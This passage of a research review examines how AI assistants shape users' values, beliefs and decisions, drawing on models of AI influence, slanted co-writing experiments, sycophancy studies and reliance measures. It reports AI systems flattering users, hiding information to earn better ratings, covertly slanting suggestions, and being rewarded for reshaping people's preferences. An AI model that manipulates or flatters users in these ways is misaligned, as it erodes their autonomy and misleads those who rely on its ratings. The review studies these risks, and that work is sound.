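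Bye and Kuhlmann's standard is more workable because the justification can vary with the case. If Ruth's developer wanted to replace her assistant to save money, it might owe her several months' notice, a copy of her notes that another assistant could read, and a chance to try the new version first. If the old version had a dangerous security flaw, the developer could reasonably act at once and explain afterwards.

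The standard also has to allow for assistants that people would be better off without. A regular gambler relies on the casino too, and closing it would disrupt his life. Bye and Kuhlmann say that users are often uniquely placed to provide evidence that distinguishes a productive support from a harmful dependency. This is true of what an assistant helps someone do, but less true of influence she can't see. To detect a slant in the weekly summaries that turned Ruth against her degree, for example, one would need the developer's records as well as her testimony.

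Protecting people from dependence can cause the kind of loss that Bye and Kuhlmann describe. They report that China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence, and that major platforms responded by removing their companion features. Millions of users lost the conversations they had built up. The rules could also have required companies to let existing users leave gradually.

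### What the law protects

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. Its more specific rules on integrity concern medicine and biology, and it doesn't define where a mind ends. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) consider how the moral right would change if minds can extend beyond the brain. It would cover much more, including some devices that now look like threats to mental integrity. But brain devices would no longer pose a uniquely serious threat, since interfering with a phone could violate the same right.

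Laws on neural data set a narrower boundary. In 2024 California added such data to its consumer privacy law, defining it as information produced by measuring activity in a person's nervous system. That definition would cover readings from an implant like Leggett's but not Ruth's conversations with her assistant. The conversations may reveal far more about what she thinks, but she would have to rely on more general privacy rules to protect them.

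Courts have sometimes given devices special treatment without calling them parts of people. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the United States Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, but not the other things in his pockets. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might mistake phones for a feature of human anatomy. Carter and Palermos welcome the remark as a step towards their view, but acknowledge that the case did not make damaging a phone an assault. The protection also covers a phone bought the day before and barely used, which on their account would not be part of its owner's mind.

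None of these protections gives Ruth a right to keep her assistant as it is. Even for implants, Cassinadri and Ienca find a gap in the regulation of what sponsors owe patients after a trial ends. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* raises another unsettled question, which is who should own an implanted device and the AI that runs it. A manufacturer that kept its property rights after the operation would own something that, on many accounts, had become part of the patient's body.

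Legislators could try to close such gaps by giving special protection to whatever is part of someone's mind. Ruiz Rivera doubts that the extended mind can reliably ground legal protections, and Clowes and colleagues identify a practical obstacle. Suppose the law forbade a storage company to look at any file that belonged to a customer's extended mind. To identify those files, the company would have to learn how often the customer used each one and whether she trusted what she found there, so it would have to monitor her thinking to respect her mental privacy. The law could avoid this by protecting all of her files, including the ones she never opens.

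## Whose goals the pair pursues when the person changes

Even if Ruth had a legal right to keep her assistant exactly as it is, that right wouldn't settle whether it should serve her earlier wishes or her present ones. Serving her earlier wishes would mean continuing to remind her of the application deadline for the degree, while serving her present ones would mean letting the subject drop. If she had just lost interest, few people would want the assistant to nag her. But it may have helped change her mind, in which case a rule that it should serve whatever she wants now would reward it for doing so.

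### Rewards that the AI can change

The assistance game avoids this problem by holding the person's goals fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, which they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has these parts:

- a set of states, s, that the world can be in;
- a set of cognitive states, θ, each covering everything that affects how the person judges things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
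- a set of actions, a, for the AI;
- the probability of each possible next world state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action;
- a reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, for each cognitive state, which gives the value of an action and its result to a person in that state.

The AI's action can therefore change the person's θ, and the same event may then be worth more or less to her. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best according to all the reward functions she could come to have.

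In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would at first rate this at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. Before he converts, Bob wants the AI never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them, but afterward he wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him the theories loses 100 in the first period and gains 100 in each later one, so it does best to convert him if there are more than two periods.

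### Ten periods with a writing assistant

Bob's case is easy to judge because hardly anyone thinks his conversion is good for him. A less dramatic example is harder to judge. Suppose a writer will use an assistant for ten periods. At first, she values a period of being coached at 5 and a period of having the work done for her at 2. After a single period of having the work done for her, she values coaching at 3 and having the work done at 9. Coaching doesn't change her values.

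The main standards all add up rewards over the ten periods:

U = Σ R<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>)

They differ in which θ they use. By her initial values, coaching is worth 10 × 5 = 50 over ten periods, and having the work done for her is worth 10 × 2 = 20. By her values at each moment, having the work done is worth 2 in the first period and 9 in each of the other nine, for a total of 83. Coaching is still worth 50, because her values don't change if she is only coached.

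| Values used to judge | Coached throughout | Work done for her throughout | The assistant should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial values | 50 | 20 | coach her |
| Her values at each moment | 50 | 83 | do the work |
| Her values at the end | 50 | 90 | do the work |
| Values endorsed on reflection, if these are the original ones | 50 | 20 | coach her |
| Values endorsed on reflection, if these are the changed ones | 30 | 90 | do the work |

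An AI that serves a person's initial values seems to have no incentive to change her, but it also ignores any later change of mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, and keeps encouraging them after he would have come to question them. Serving initial values can still lead an AI to influence people. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An AI serving his initial values would turn him into a poet and keep him one, whatever he said later.

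Judging each period by her values at the time respects the person who is living through it, but it also gives the AI a reason to make her easier to satisfy. If the writer used the assistant for only one period, coaching would score higher, by 5 to 2. Over two periods, having the work done scores higher, by 11 to 10, and each further period adds 4 to its lead. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases with two sets of values and a change that can't be reversed. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing the person if her average satisfaction in the long run is higher after the change than it could be without it. They think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using this standard.

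An AI that looked only one period ahead would coach the writer, since 5 is more than 2. But looking only one period ahead doesn't solve the problem in every case. Clickbait gets a website more clicks today but loses its users' trust later, so a system that ignores the future will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

The case for using her final values is that people often judge things better in retrospect, but the AI helps shape those values. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, in which people choose between answers after reading them. A model trained this way can get higher ratings by using flattery or hiding information to persuade its raters.

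Using the values she would endorse on reflection fits best with the idea of autonomy, but the numbers don't show which values those are. Looking back, she might think that wanting to write was worth more than an easy life, or that she had only ever wanted a book with her name on it. She would also have to reflect using one set of values or the other, unless she could somehow set both aside.

The same numbers could describe a man who values an evening of television at 5 and an evening at the opera at 2, until one visit to the opera changes these values to 3 and 9. Few people would want his friends to keep him away from opera for the sake of his initial values. Carroll and colleagues say of their own examples that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look welcome. The reason we worry more about the writer than about the opera-goer must therefore lie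 outside the formula, perhaps in how the change came about or in what each of them gave up.

Part of this could be built into the model. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express what people think about being changed, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change itself. If the writer minded the change as much as losing 40 points, the score for having the work done would fall from 83 to 43, and coaching would score higher. This is closer to Christman's account of autonomy, in which autonomy depends partly on whether a person would have resisted a desire's development if she had paid attention to it. But the changed writer may not mind the change at all, so someone still has to decide whose view of it counts.

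### Why not forbid influence?

A designer might try to avoid these choices by requiring the AI to leave people's values exactly as they would have been without it. This works for the writer only because the example assumes that coaching doesn't change her. A good coach does change a writer, who may come to care about rhythm and dislike phrases she used to like. A ban on all influence would forbid such coaching, and would also forbid a teacher from giving a child a taste for algebra or a therapist from helping a client stop wanting to punish himself. Since θ includes beliefs, it would even forbid an assistant from telling Ruth the true cost of a degree if that affected how she judged the plan. Carroll and colleagues find that this rule prevents the AI from doing anything in most of their examples.

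Someone who never used the AI would still be influenced in other ways. If Ruth had never used an assistant, her overbearing chairman might have talked her out of the degree.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more permissive rule. The AI may influence a person if the result is at least as good as having no AI by every set of values she could come to have. Among the options that pass, it should choose one for which any alternative that is better by some of those values is worse by others. Suppose the writer values working alone at 4 a period at first, and at 1 after the change. Ten periods alone are then worth 40 by her initial values and 10 by her changed ones. Having everything done for her is worth only 20 by her initial values, so the rule excludes it. Coaching throughout is worth 50 and 30, so it passes. The assistant could also do the work in up to three of the ten periods and coach her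 in the rest. With three, the totals are 41 and 48. The rule doesn't determine which of these options the assistant should choose.

The rule has a worse problem if the writer can't bear to work alone and values doing so at 0 both before and after the change. Having everything done for her is worth 20 to her before the change and 90 after, so the rule permits it. The rule therefore gives the AI more freedom to change people who are less able to manage without it. But for Bob it permits only inaction, because his two selves disagree completely.

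Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make difficult judgements about which influences are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends who are changing without a theory of how to do it.

### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. They regard informed preferences, or what a person would want if she knew more and thought harder, as only a partial answer. Informed preferences would help Ruth if she dropped the degree because she thought it cost twice as much as it does, but they don't help the writer, who needn't be mistaken about anything before or after the change.

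Another option is to combine her earlier and later values, but this requires deciding how much weight each set gets. If they count equally, coaching scores 50 + 30 = 80 and having the work done scores 20 + 90 = 110. Coaching wins only if her earlier values count more than twice as much as her later ones, and any particular ratio seems hard to justify.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI with the norms appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, those norms come from the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It doesn't manipulate the person's values, but lets them grow or even drift, provided this happens in acceptable ways. It respects other people, and may refuse to help the person harm them.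 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training already works somewhat like this, because companies ask raters which answer is more helpful or truthful, rather than which one they personally want.

The role the writer gave the assistant can settle her case without any comparison of 50 with 83. If she asked it to be her tutor, it shouldn't write her essays, however much she would come to enjoy that. If she asked it to be her ghostwriter, it should write them, and she would have reason to complain if it kept trying to teach her.

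Ruth's assistant is a harder case because it is her secretary in the morning, her adviser on builders by lunch and something like a confidante in the evening. As a secretary, it only has to summarise her busy week, but as a confidante that knows how much the degree once meant to her, it should perhaps ask what has happened to the plan. The ideal also relies on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable ways of changing someone's values, which Carroll and colleagues found hard to specify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to specify it either. They want the people affected to negotiate the standards, much as doctors' duties aren't decided by one doctor and one patient alone. That seems better than trying to settle the question in a reward function, though a developer that profits from dependent users has a financial interest in which standards are chosen.

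### Writing with a slanted assistant

How much this matters depends partly on how much assistants affect what people think. The clearest experiments concern opinions on public questions, which are easier to measure than someone's hopes for a degree.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how their text might continue, based on GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. Hidden instructions made its suggestions positive about social media's effect on society in one group and negative in the other. Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

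Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of the favourable assistant's users said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. These shifts in opinion were small by statistical convention, about a fifth of a standard deviation each way.

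Laziness doesn't explain the result, because participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistant also affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing them. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those whose own view the assistant probably contradicted, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only at the end what they had thought before the task, because people who have just stated a view tend to stick to it. The assistant had slightly shifted those answers too. Random assignment makes the average difference between the groups credible, but we can't tell from the experiment which individuals changed their minds.

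Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two further experiments with 2,582 people, and published their plans in advance (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't realise the assistant was biased. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, though that figure comes from a news aggregator.

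Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports two findings that matter especially for autonomy. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent their attitudes from shifting, and biased suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. If the arguments were equally good in both cases, something other than their quality was changing people's minds.

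Digital Watch reports that the researchers attribute the shift to people in effect writing the slanted opinion themselves, which can make them believe it. That can't be the whole explanation if, as Particle.news reports, people's opinions shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) finds that people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on the assistant's. This may also explain the shift, because someone who rejects a suggestion has still spent time thinking about it instead of coming up with her own idea. Ruth might delete every discouraging sentence about the degree from a draft and still have spent the evening thinking about reasons not to apply.

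Both teams deliberately gave their assistants a strong slant, so their results show what a biased assistant can do in a few minutes, but not how far an ordinary assistant moves people or whether the effect lasts.

### Flattery

An assistant can influence a person's judgement simply by agreeing with her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattering responses affect people who are in a conflict with someone. In one analysis, flattery made people rate themselves 2.1 points higher on how right they had been and 1.4 points lower on how likely they were to repair the relationship. In another set of estimates, the effects were smaller, at about 1.0 and 0.5 points, and hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the type of conflict.

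People nevertheless rated the flattering responses as better, trusted their source more, and were more inclined to come back for advice. Flattery made people surer that they were right by about the same amount whether or not the AI sounded human, so a friendly, human-sounding manner doesn't explain the effect on judgement.

This is a small-scale example of the final-values standard. Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her deputy and asks her assistant who was in the wrong. If it says that he was, she feels vindicated and rates the answer highly. By the time she rates it, the answer has already made her more certain that she was right. A developer who trains on such ratings will get more answers like it. The ratings don't include the view of the deputy, who might have received an apology if the assistant had answered differently.

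Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions, which are weaker evidence than their actions. Some participants may also have been right about the conflict, in which case agreement was the honest answer. But flattery by itself gives a person no new information about who was at fault, so it is a poor reason to become more certain.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can show that an influence is possible, but not how often it occurs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied frequency by analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude over a week in December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values.

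A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm, using Claude models to classify the conversations. For instance, the AI might confirm a delusion, or a user might let it judge who is a good person or have it script every message to a partner. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

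The rate varies widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. On these figures, Ruth's emails about roofs would carry little risk for her, and her evening talks about her life would carry rather more.

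The AI rarely invented things outright. Much more often, a user sought confirmation of a belief, the AI gave it, and the user then expanded the belief. In most groups of conversations with this problem, the distortion grew as the conversations went on. People worry about this kind of feedback loop developing over long use, but here it occurred within a single conversation.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. In the second group, users typically sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers regard these rates as a lower bound, because most people who regret taking an assistant's advice have no reason to tell it so.

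To see how users felt about such conversations, the team sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs. They were below average only where users showed signs, often including regret, of having judged or acted against their own values.

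Such ratings would be a poor guide for training, but developers don't usually train directly on them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Picking the answers that this particular model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering, so it offered little protection against them.

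The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to confide in them, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study has other limits. Lead author Mrinank Sharma and his colleague Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes both the assistant and the models that classified the conversations. The main classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is not a demanding test on a four-level scale. The team also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over months, which Ruth's case would require.

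### Changed opinions and lost autonomy

A person can change her mind without losing any autonomy. If Ruth's assistant had shown her accurate cost figures for the degree, and she had thought them over and decided against it, the assistant would have influenced her as a good adviser does. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't count a change in behaviour as disempowering in itself. Someone can also lose autonomy while her opinions stay the same, for instance if she now holds them only because an assistant keeps repeating them.

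The co-writing experiments measure opinions, and a shift of half a point on the death penalty could be either kind of change. Most participants didn't notice the slant, which is suggestive on Christman's account, but the experiments don't establish that they would have resisted if they had noticed. The comparison with ready-made arguments provides stronger evidence, since it suggests that part of the shift didn't depend on the reasons people were given. The failure of warnings is ambiguous, because participants who heard about the bias after writing and kept their new opinion may have been unable to let go of it, or may have thought it over and agreed.

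The flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues have a similar advantage, but they don't show how participants would have judged their own certainty after learning its source.

Only Sharma and colleagues look for signs that people disown what they did. Regret is a useful sign, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of autonomy. Someone may freely choose to send a message and later regret it because it ended a relationship. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs kept them and expressed no regret. A person who has been changed thoroughly by an influence will no longer object to it, so a measure based on regret will tend to miss the worst cases.

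In a better experiment, researchers would tell participants exactly how the assistant had been slanted and show them what it would have suggested with the opposite slant. Some weeks later, after participants had written on the subject alone, researchers would ask for their opinion again and whether they minded having been influenced. People who went back to their old opinion and resented the influence would have a strong claim to have lost some control over what they thought. Those who kept the new opinion and could defend it against the other side's suggestions would look more like people who had learnt something.

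A friend could try a version of this with Ruth by going through her diary for the past year, without the assistant, and counting the evenings she had free. If there were three a week, and the assistant's summaries had led her to think there were none, she might be angry and send off for the forms. Or she might find that she would still rather not spend those evenings studying.

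## Whether the person still decides

An assistant could leave Ruth's values unchanged and still do so much of her thinking that she decides very little. When she hired the builder, she may have used the assistant's comparison to weigh the two quotes, or she may have simply approved the firm it ranked higher. An onlooker couldn't have told which, because in either case she read the comparison and hired that firm.

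### When to follow the AI

Experimenters usually approach this question by studying reliance, or acting on an AI's output. Under the traditional definition, set out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a person over-relies when she accepts a wrong recommendation and under-relies when she rejects a right one. Some researchers also record her view before she sees the recommendation, since she may already agree with it.

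Suppose Ruth and her assistant each judge whether 100 builders' quotes are fair. Ruth is right 70 per cent of the time and the assistant 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent of cases, so at least one of them is right in 94 per cent. If she follows the assistant in a random half of cases and her own view in the rest, she is right in 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if she follows it every time.

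A quote is either fair or unfair, so Ruth and the assistant agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They disagree on the other 38 quotes, where the assistant is right 24 times and Ruth 14 times. Her score depends entirely on how she handles these disagreements.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely, called reliance loss, from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions, called discrimination loss. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when the two disagree. It then compares her with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always on the best occasions. Reliance loss is the amount by which this ideal decision-maker falls short of the best possible score, and discrimination loss is whatever the person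 loses beyond that.

| What Ruth does in the 38 disagreements | Correct answers out of 100 | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the assistant every time | 80 | 14 | 0 |
| Follows it 19 times, at random | 75 | 5 | 14 |
| Follows it 24 times, at random | about 76 | 0 | about 18 |
| Follows it exactly when it is right | 94 | 0 | 0 |

The table gives the losses as numbers of correct answers, while Guo and colleagues divide them by the most that combining the two judges could add, which here is 94 − 80 = 14. If Ruth follows the assistant 24 times at random, she follows it the right number of times but still gets fewer answers right than if she had followed it every time. How often she agrees with it is therefore a poor measure of how well she is judging.

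She can be right in 94 cases only if something in the quotes shows whether she or the assistant is right. If nothing does, her best policy is to follow the assistant every time and be right in 80 cases. She would then accept 20 wrong recommendations, and each would count as over-reliance under the traditional definition, even though she had no better policy.

The distinction can change what an experiment seems to show. Guo and colleagues re-examined a study in which people answered questions from an American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, and the original researchers suspected that this was why explanations hadn't improved their scores. But Guo and colleagues found that following the AI too often lowered scores very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered them far more, so a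 general warning to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem.

### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone (both figures are Hedges' g).

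When the person was better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the combination 69 per cent. A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves.

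The kind of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options and seemed to gain when people created something, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On these averages, Ruth has more reason to expect a benefit from her assistant when she writes letters than when she picks a builder.

The hotel-review results are also evidence that people do more than approve what an AI proposes. If participants had approved everything, they would have scored 73 per cent, as the AI did. They scored 69 per cent because they sometimes overruled it, and were wrong more often than right when they did. A person who still exercises judgement can therefore make the pair less accurate than one who approves everything.

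These experiments mostly predate today's language models, and Margondai and colleagues point out that many used simple classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results bear on the second comparison. The researchers checked the agents' work only on a small scale. The studies also varied a great deal, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use. Still, the pattern is the same as in the older studies, and the two sets of studies overlap very little.

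### Cognitive surrender

Averages like these don't show what people do when the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this by planting errors in the AI's answers to seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a roof and a gutter cost £1,100 together, and the roof costs £1,000 more than the gutter. The gutter costs £50, but many people say £100.

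In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93 per cent of the time and wrong ones 80 per cent.

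People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 31 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Chatbot users' confidence averaged 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence wasn't significantly lower if they happened to get more wrong answers.

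Shaw and Nave call the unthinking acceptance of an AI's answers cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about the whole. Across their three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot followed it 73 per cent of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender.

That figure probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The planted answer already tempts people, so some participants would have given it unaided. Others may have thought through the chatbot's justification and mistakenly found it convincing. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 31 per cent is better evidence of the chatbot's influence, because it comes from comparing people with and without access to it.

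In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learnt after every puzzle whether they had been right. They still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92 per cent of the time rather than 88. In Guo and colleagues' terms, they became better at discriminating between right and wrong answers, rather than simply trusting the chatbot less.

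### Feedback and the choice not to answer

Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, so their experiment can't show which helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately. Their participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. With feedback after each conversation, people came to side with the reliable AI 67 per cent of the time and with the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right 38 per cent.

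Trust in the AI tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. Ruth gets such evidence about only some of her decisions. If a comparison of builders leaves out the scaffolding, she finds out when the bill arrives. But she never learns how the builder she rejected would have done, and nothing as clear as a bill will show her whether she should have taken the degree.

Declining to answer is also a decision, and an AI can make it less likely. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong and let participants decline to answer any of them. In the first of five experiments, people without the AI declined 36 per cent of the time, and those who could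 consult it declined 6 per cent. In another experiment, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers was 28 per cent without it and 10 per cent with it.

In the same experiment, paying people 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one raised correct answers among those with the AI to 17 per cent, still well below the score of unpaid people without it. When the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, people declined it 1 per cent of the time if no money was at stake and 7 per cent if it was.

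Because following good advice is usually rational, Marcoccia and colleagues used bad advice to rule out that explanation. They only partly succeeded, since participants may have expected the AI to be as good at film questions as it is at many others, which would make following it a reasonable mistake. But people who can't check an answer have little reason to become so much surer of it. The results suggest that having an answer at hand changes people's sense of whether they know enough to decide. Ruth, who might once have told her trustees that she didn't know whether a wall needed rebuilding, might now give them the assistant's view as her own.

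### Feeling in control

Asking people whether they still feel in charge seems a simple way to find out whether they are. Researchers call the feeling of controlling one's actions the "sense of agency" and call the feeling that a result is one's own "psychological ownership". They often measure such feelings by having people rate statements, such as "I felt in control during the writing process" in *Who Thinks First?* (2026).

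The two feelings vary with what people do. According to *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), writers feel less ownership of a text the less of it they write, and paragraph-long suggestions may improve the writing but reduce that feeling. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), most users of an AI writing assistant felt strong ownership because they could write their own text and didn't feel nudged. Wilkins, in *Study Finds AI Use Eats Away at Users' Confidence*, reports research by Sarah Baldeo in which people who edited, questioned or discarded an AI's output felt more confidence and more ownership of the output than people who relied heavily on the AI. Editing may have made people more confident, or confident people may edit more.

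*Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites an experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt more ownership of a text when they had more influence over it, but not when the system merely personalised it. If influence over the words is what matters, a person's feeling of ownership may be a fair guide to it.

Feeling that a text is hers is a poor guide to whether a person decided what it says. Suppose Ruth's assistant drafts a letter accepting a donor's conditions, then invites her to choose the tone, move a paragraph and rewrite the ending. She works hard on the letter and may feel that it is hers, without ever having considered refusing the conditions. A person can notice how much she types and whether she is free to reject a suggestion, but she can't easily notice an option that nobody offered her. Most participants in the co-writing experiments missed even a slant that was visible on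 the screen. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) warns that people may feel less ownership when a system's influence is hard to perceive, so hidden influence won't always leave them feeling in control, but they can't tell from the feeling where the influence lies.

A feeling of having lost control deserves more weight than a feeling of being in control, because someone who feels in control may just not have noticed what is missing. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students said they were ashamed of relying on AI instead of using what they knew, and frustrated by its confident mistakes. They had stopped evaluating what it produced, and they came to rely on it more. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, they kept doing something they would rather not have done. Someone who feels this way has a complaint that a good result doesn't resolve.

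### Remedies for over-reliance

Designers can require a person to give her own answer before she sees the AI's. If Ruth writes down which builder she prefers and why, she can compare her choice with the assistant's ranking, and anyone reviewing her decisions can see when the assistant changed her mind. The evidence that this improves decisions is mixed. Guo and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's and then revised it, while others saw the AI's from the start. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think that conclusion should be reconsidered, because the best achievable scores differed between the groups.

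Making people think also has drawbacks. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes Harvard research on "forcing functions", which interrupt people so that they think before accepting advice. Participants disliked them, and those who already tended to reason carefully benefited most. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were less often misled by the faulty chatbot. Forcing functions may therefore be least useful to the people who most need them. Giuseppe Riva, one of the researchers behind System 0, told the magazine that doctors and lawyers may tolerate the extra effort, but that people typically abandon consumer products that require it.

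Explanations are less of a burden but don't reliably help. In the law-school experiment, they improved people's answers when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations or from displays of the AI's confidence. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more when the AI gave explanations, but this is a correlation across studies, so the explanations may not have caused the difference.

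Knowing how reliable an AI is may help people more than an account of its reasoning. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues found less discrimination loss, the loss from misjudging when to follow the AI, among people who knew the AI's overall accuracy than among those who saw a heat map explaining its answer. But the AI was so much better than the participants that following it every time was close to the best they could do. It is also hard to get a trustworthy figure by asking a language model how confident it is. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models' stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not their answers were right.

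An assistant could also ask questions instead of giving answers. Before Ruth saw any ranking, it might ask whether both quotes included scaffolding and how much she minded a late finish. She would then do more of the judging herself. But if she is right about 70 per cent of quotes and the assistant is right about 80 per cent, she could make ten more mistakes in every hundred than if she had followed its answers, unless its questions improved her judgement. Questions also steer people, so an assistant that asked only about price would keep her attention on price.

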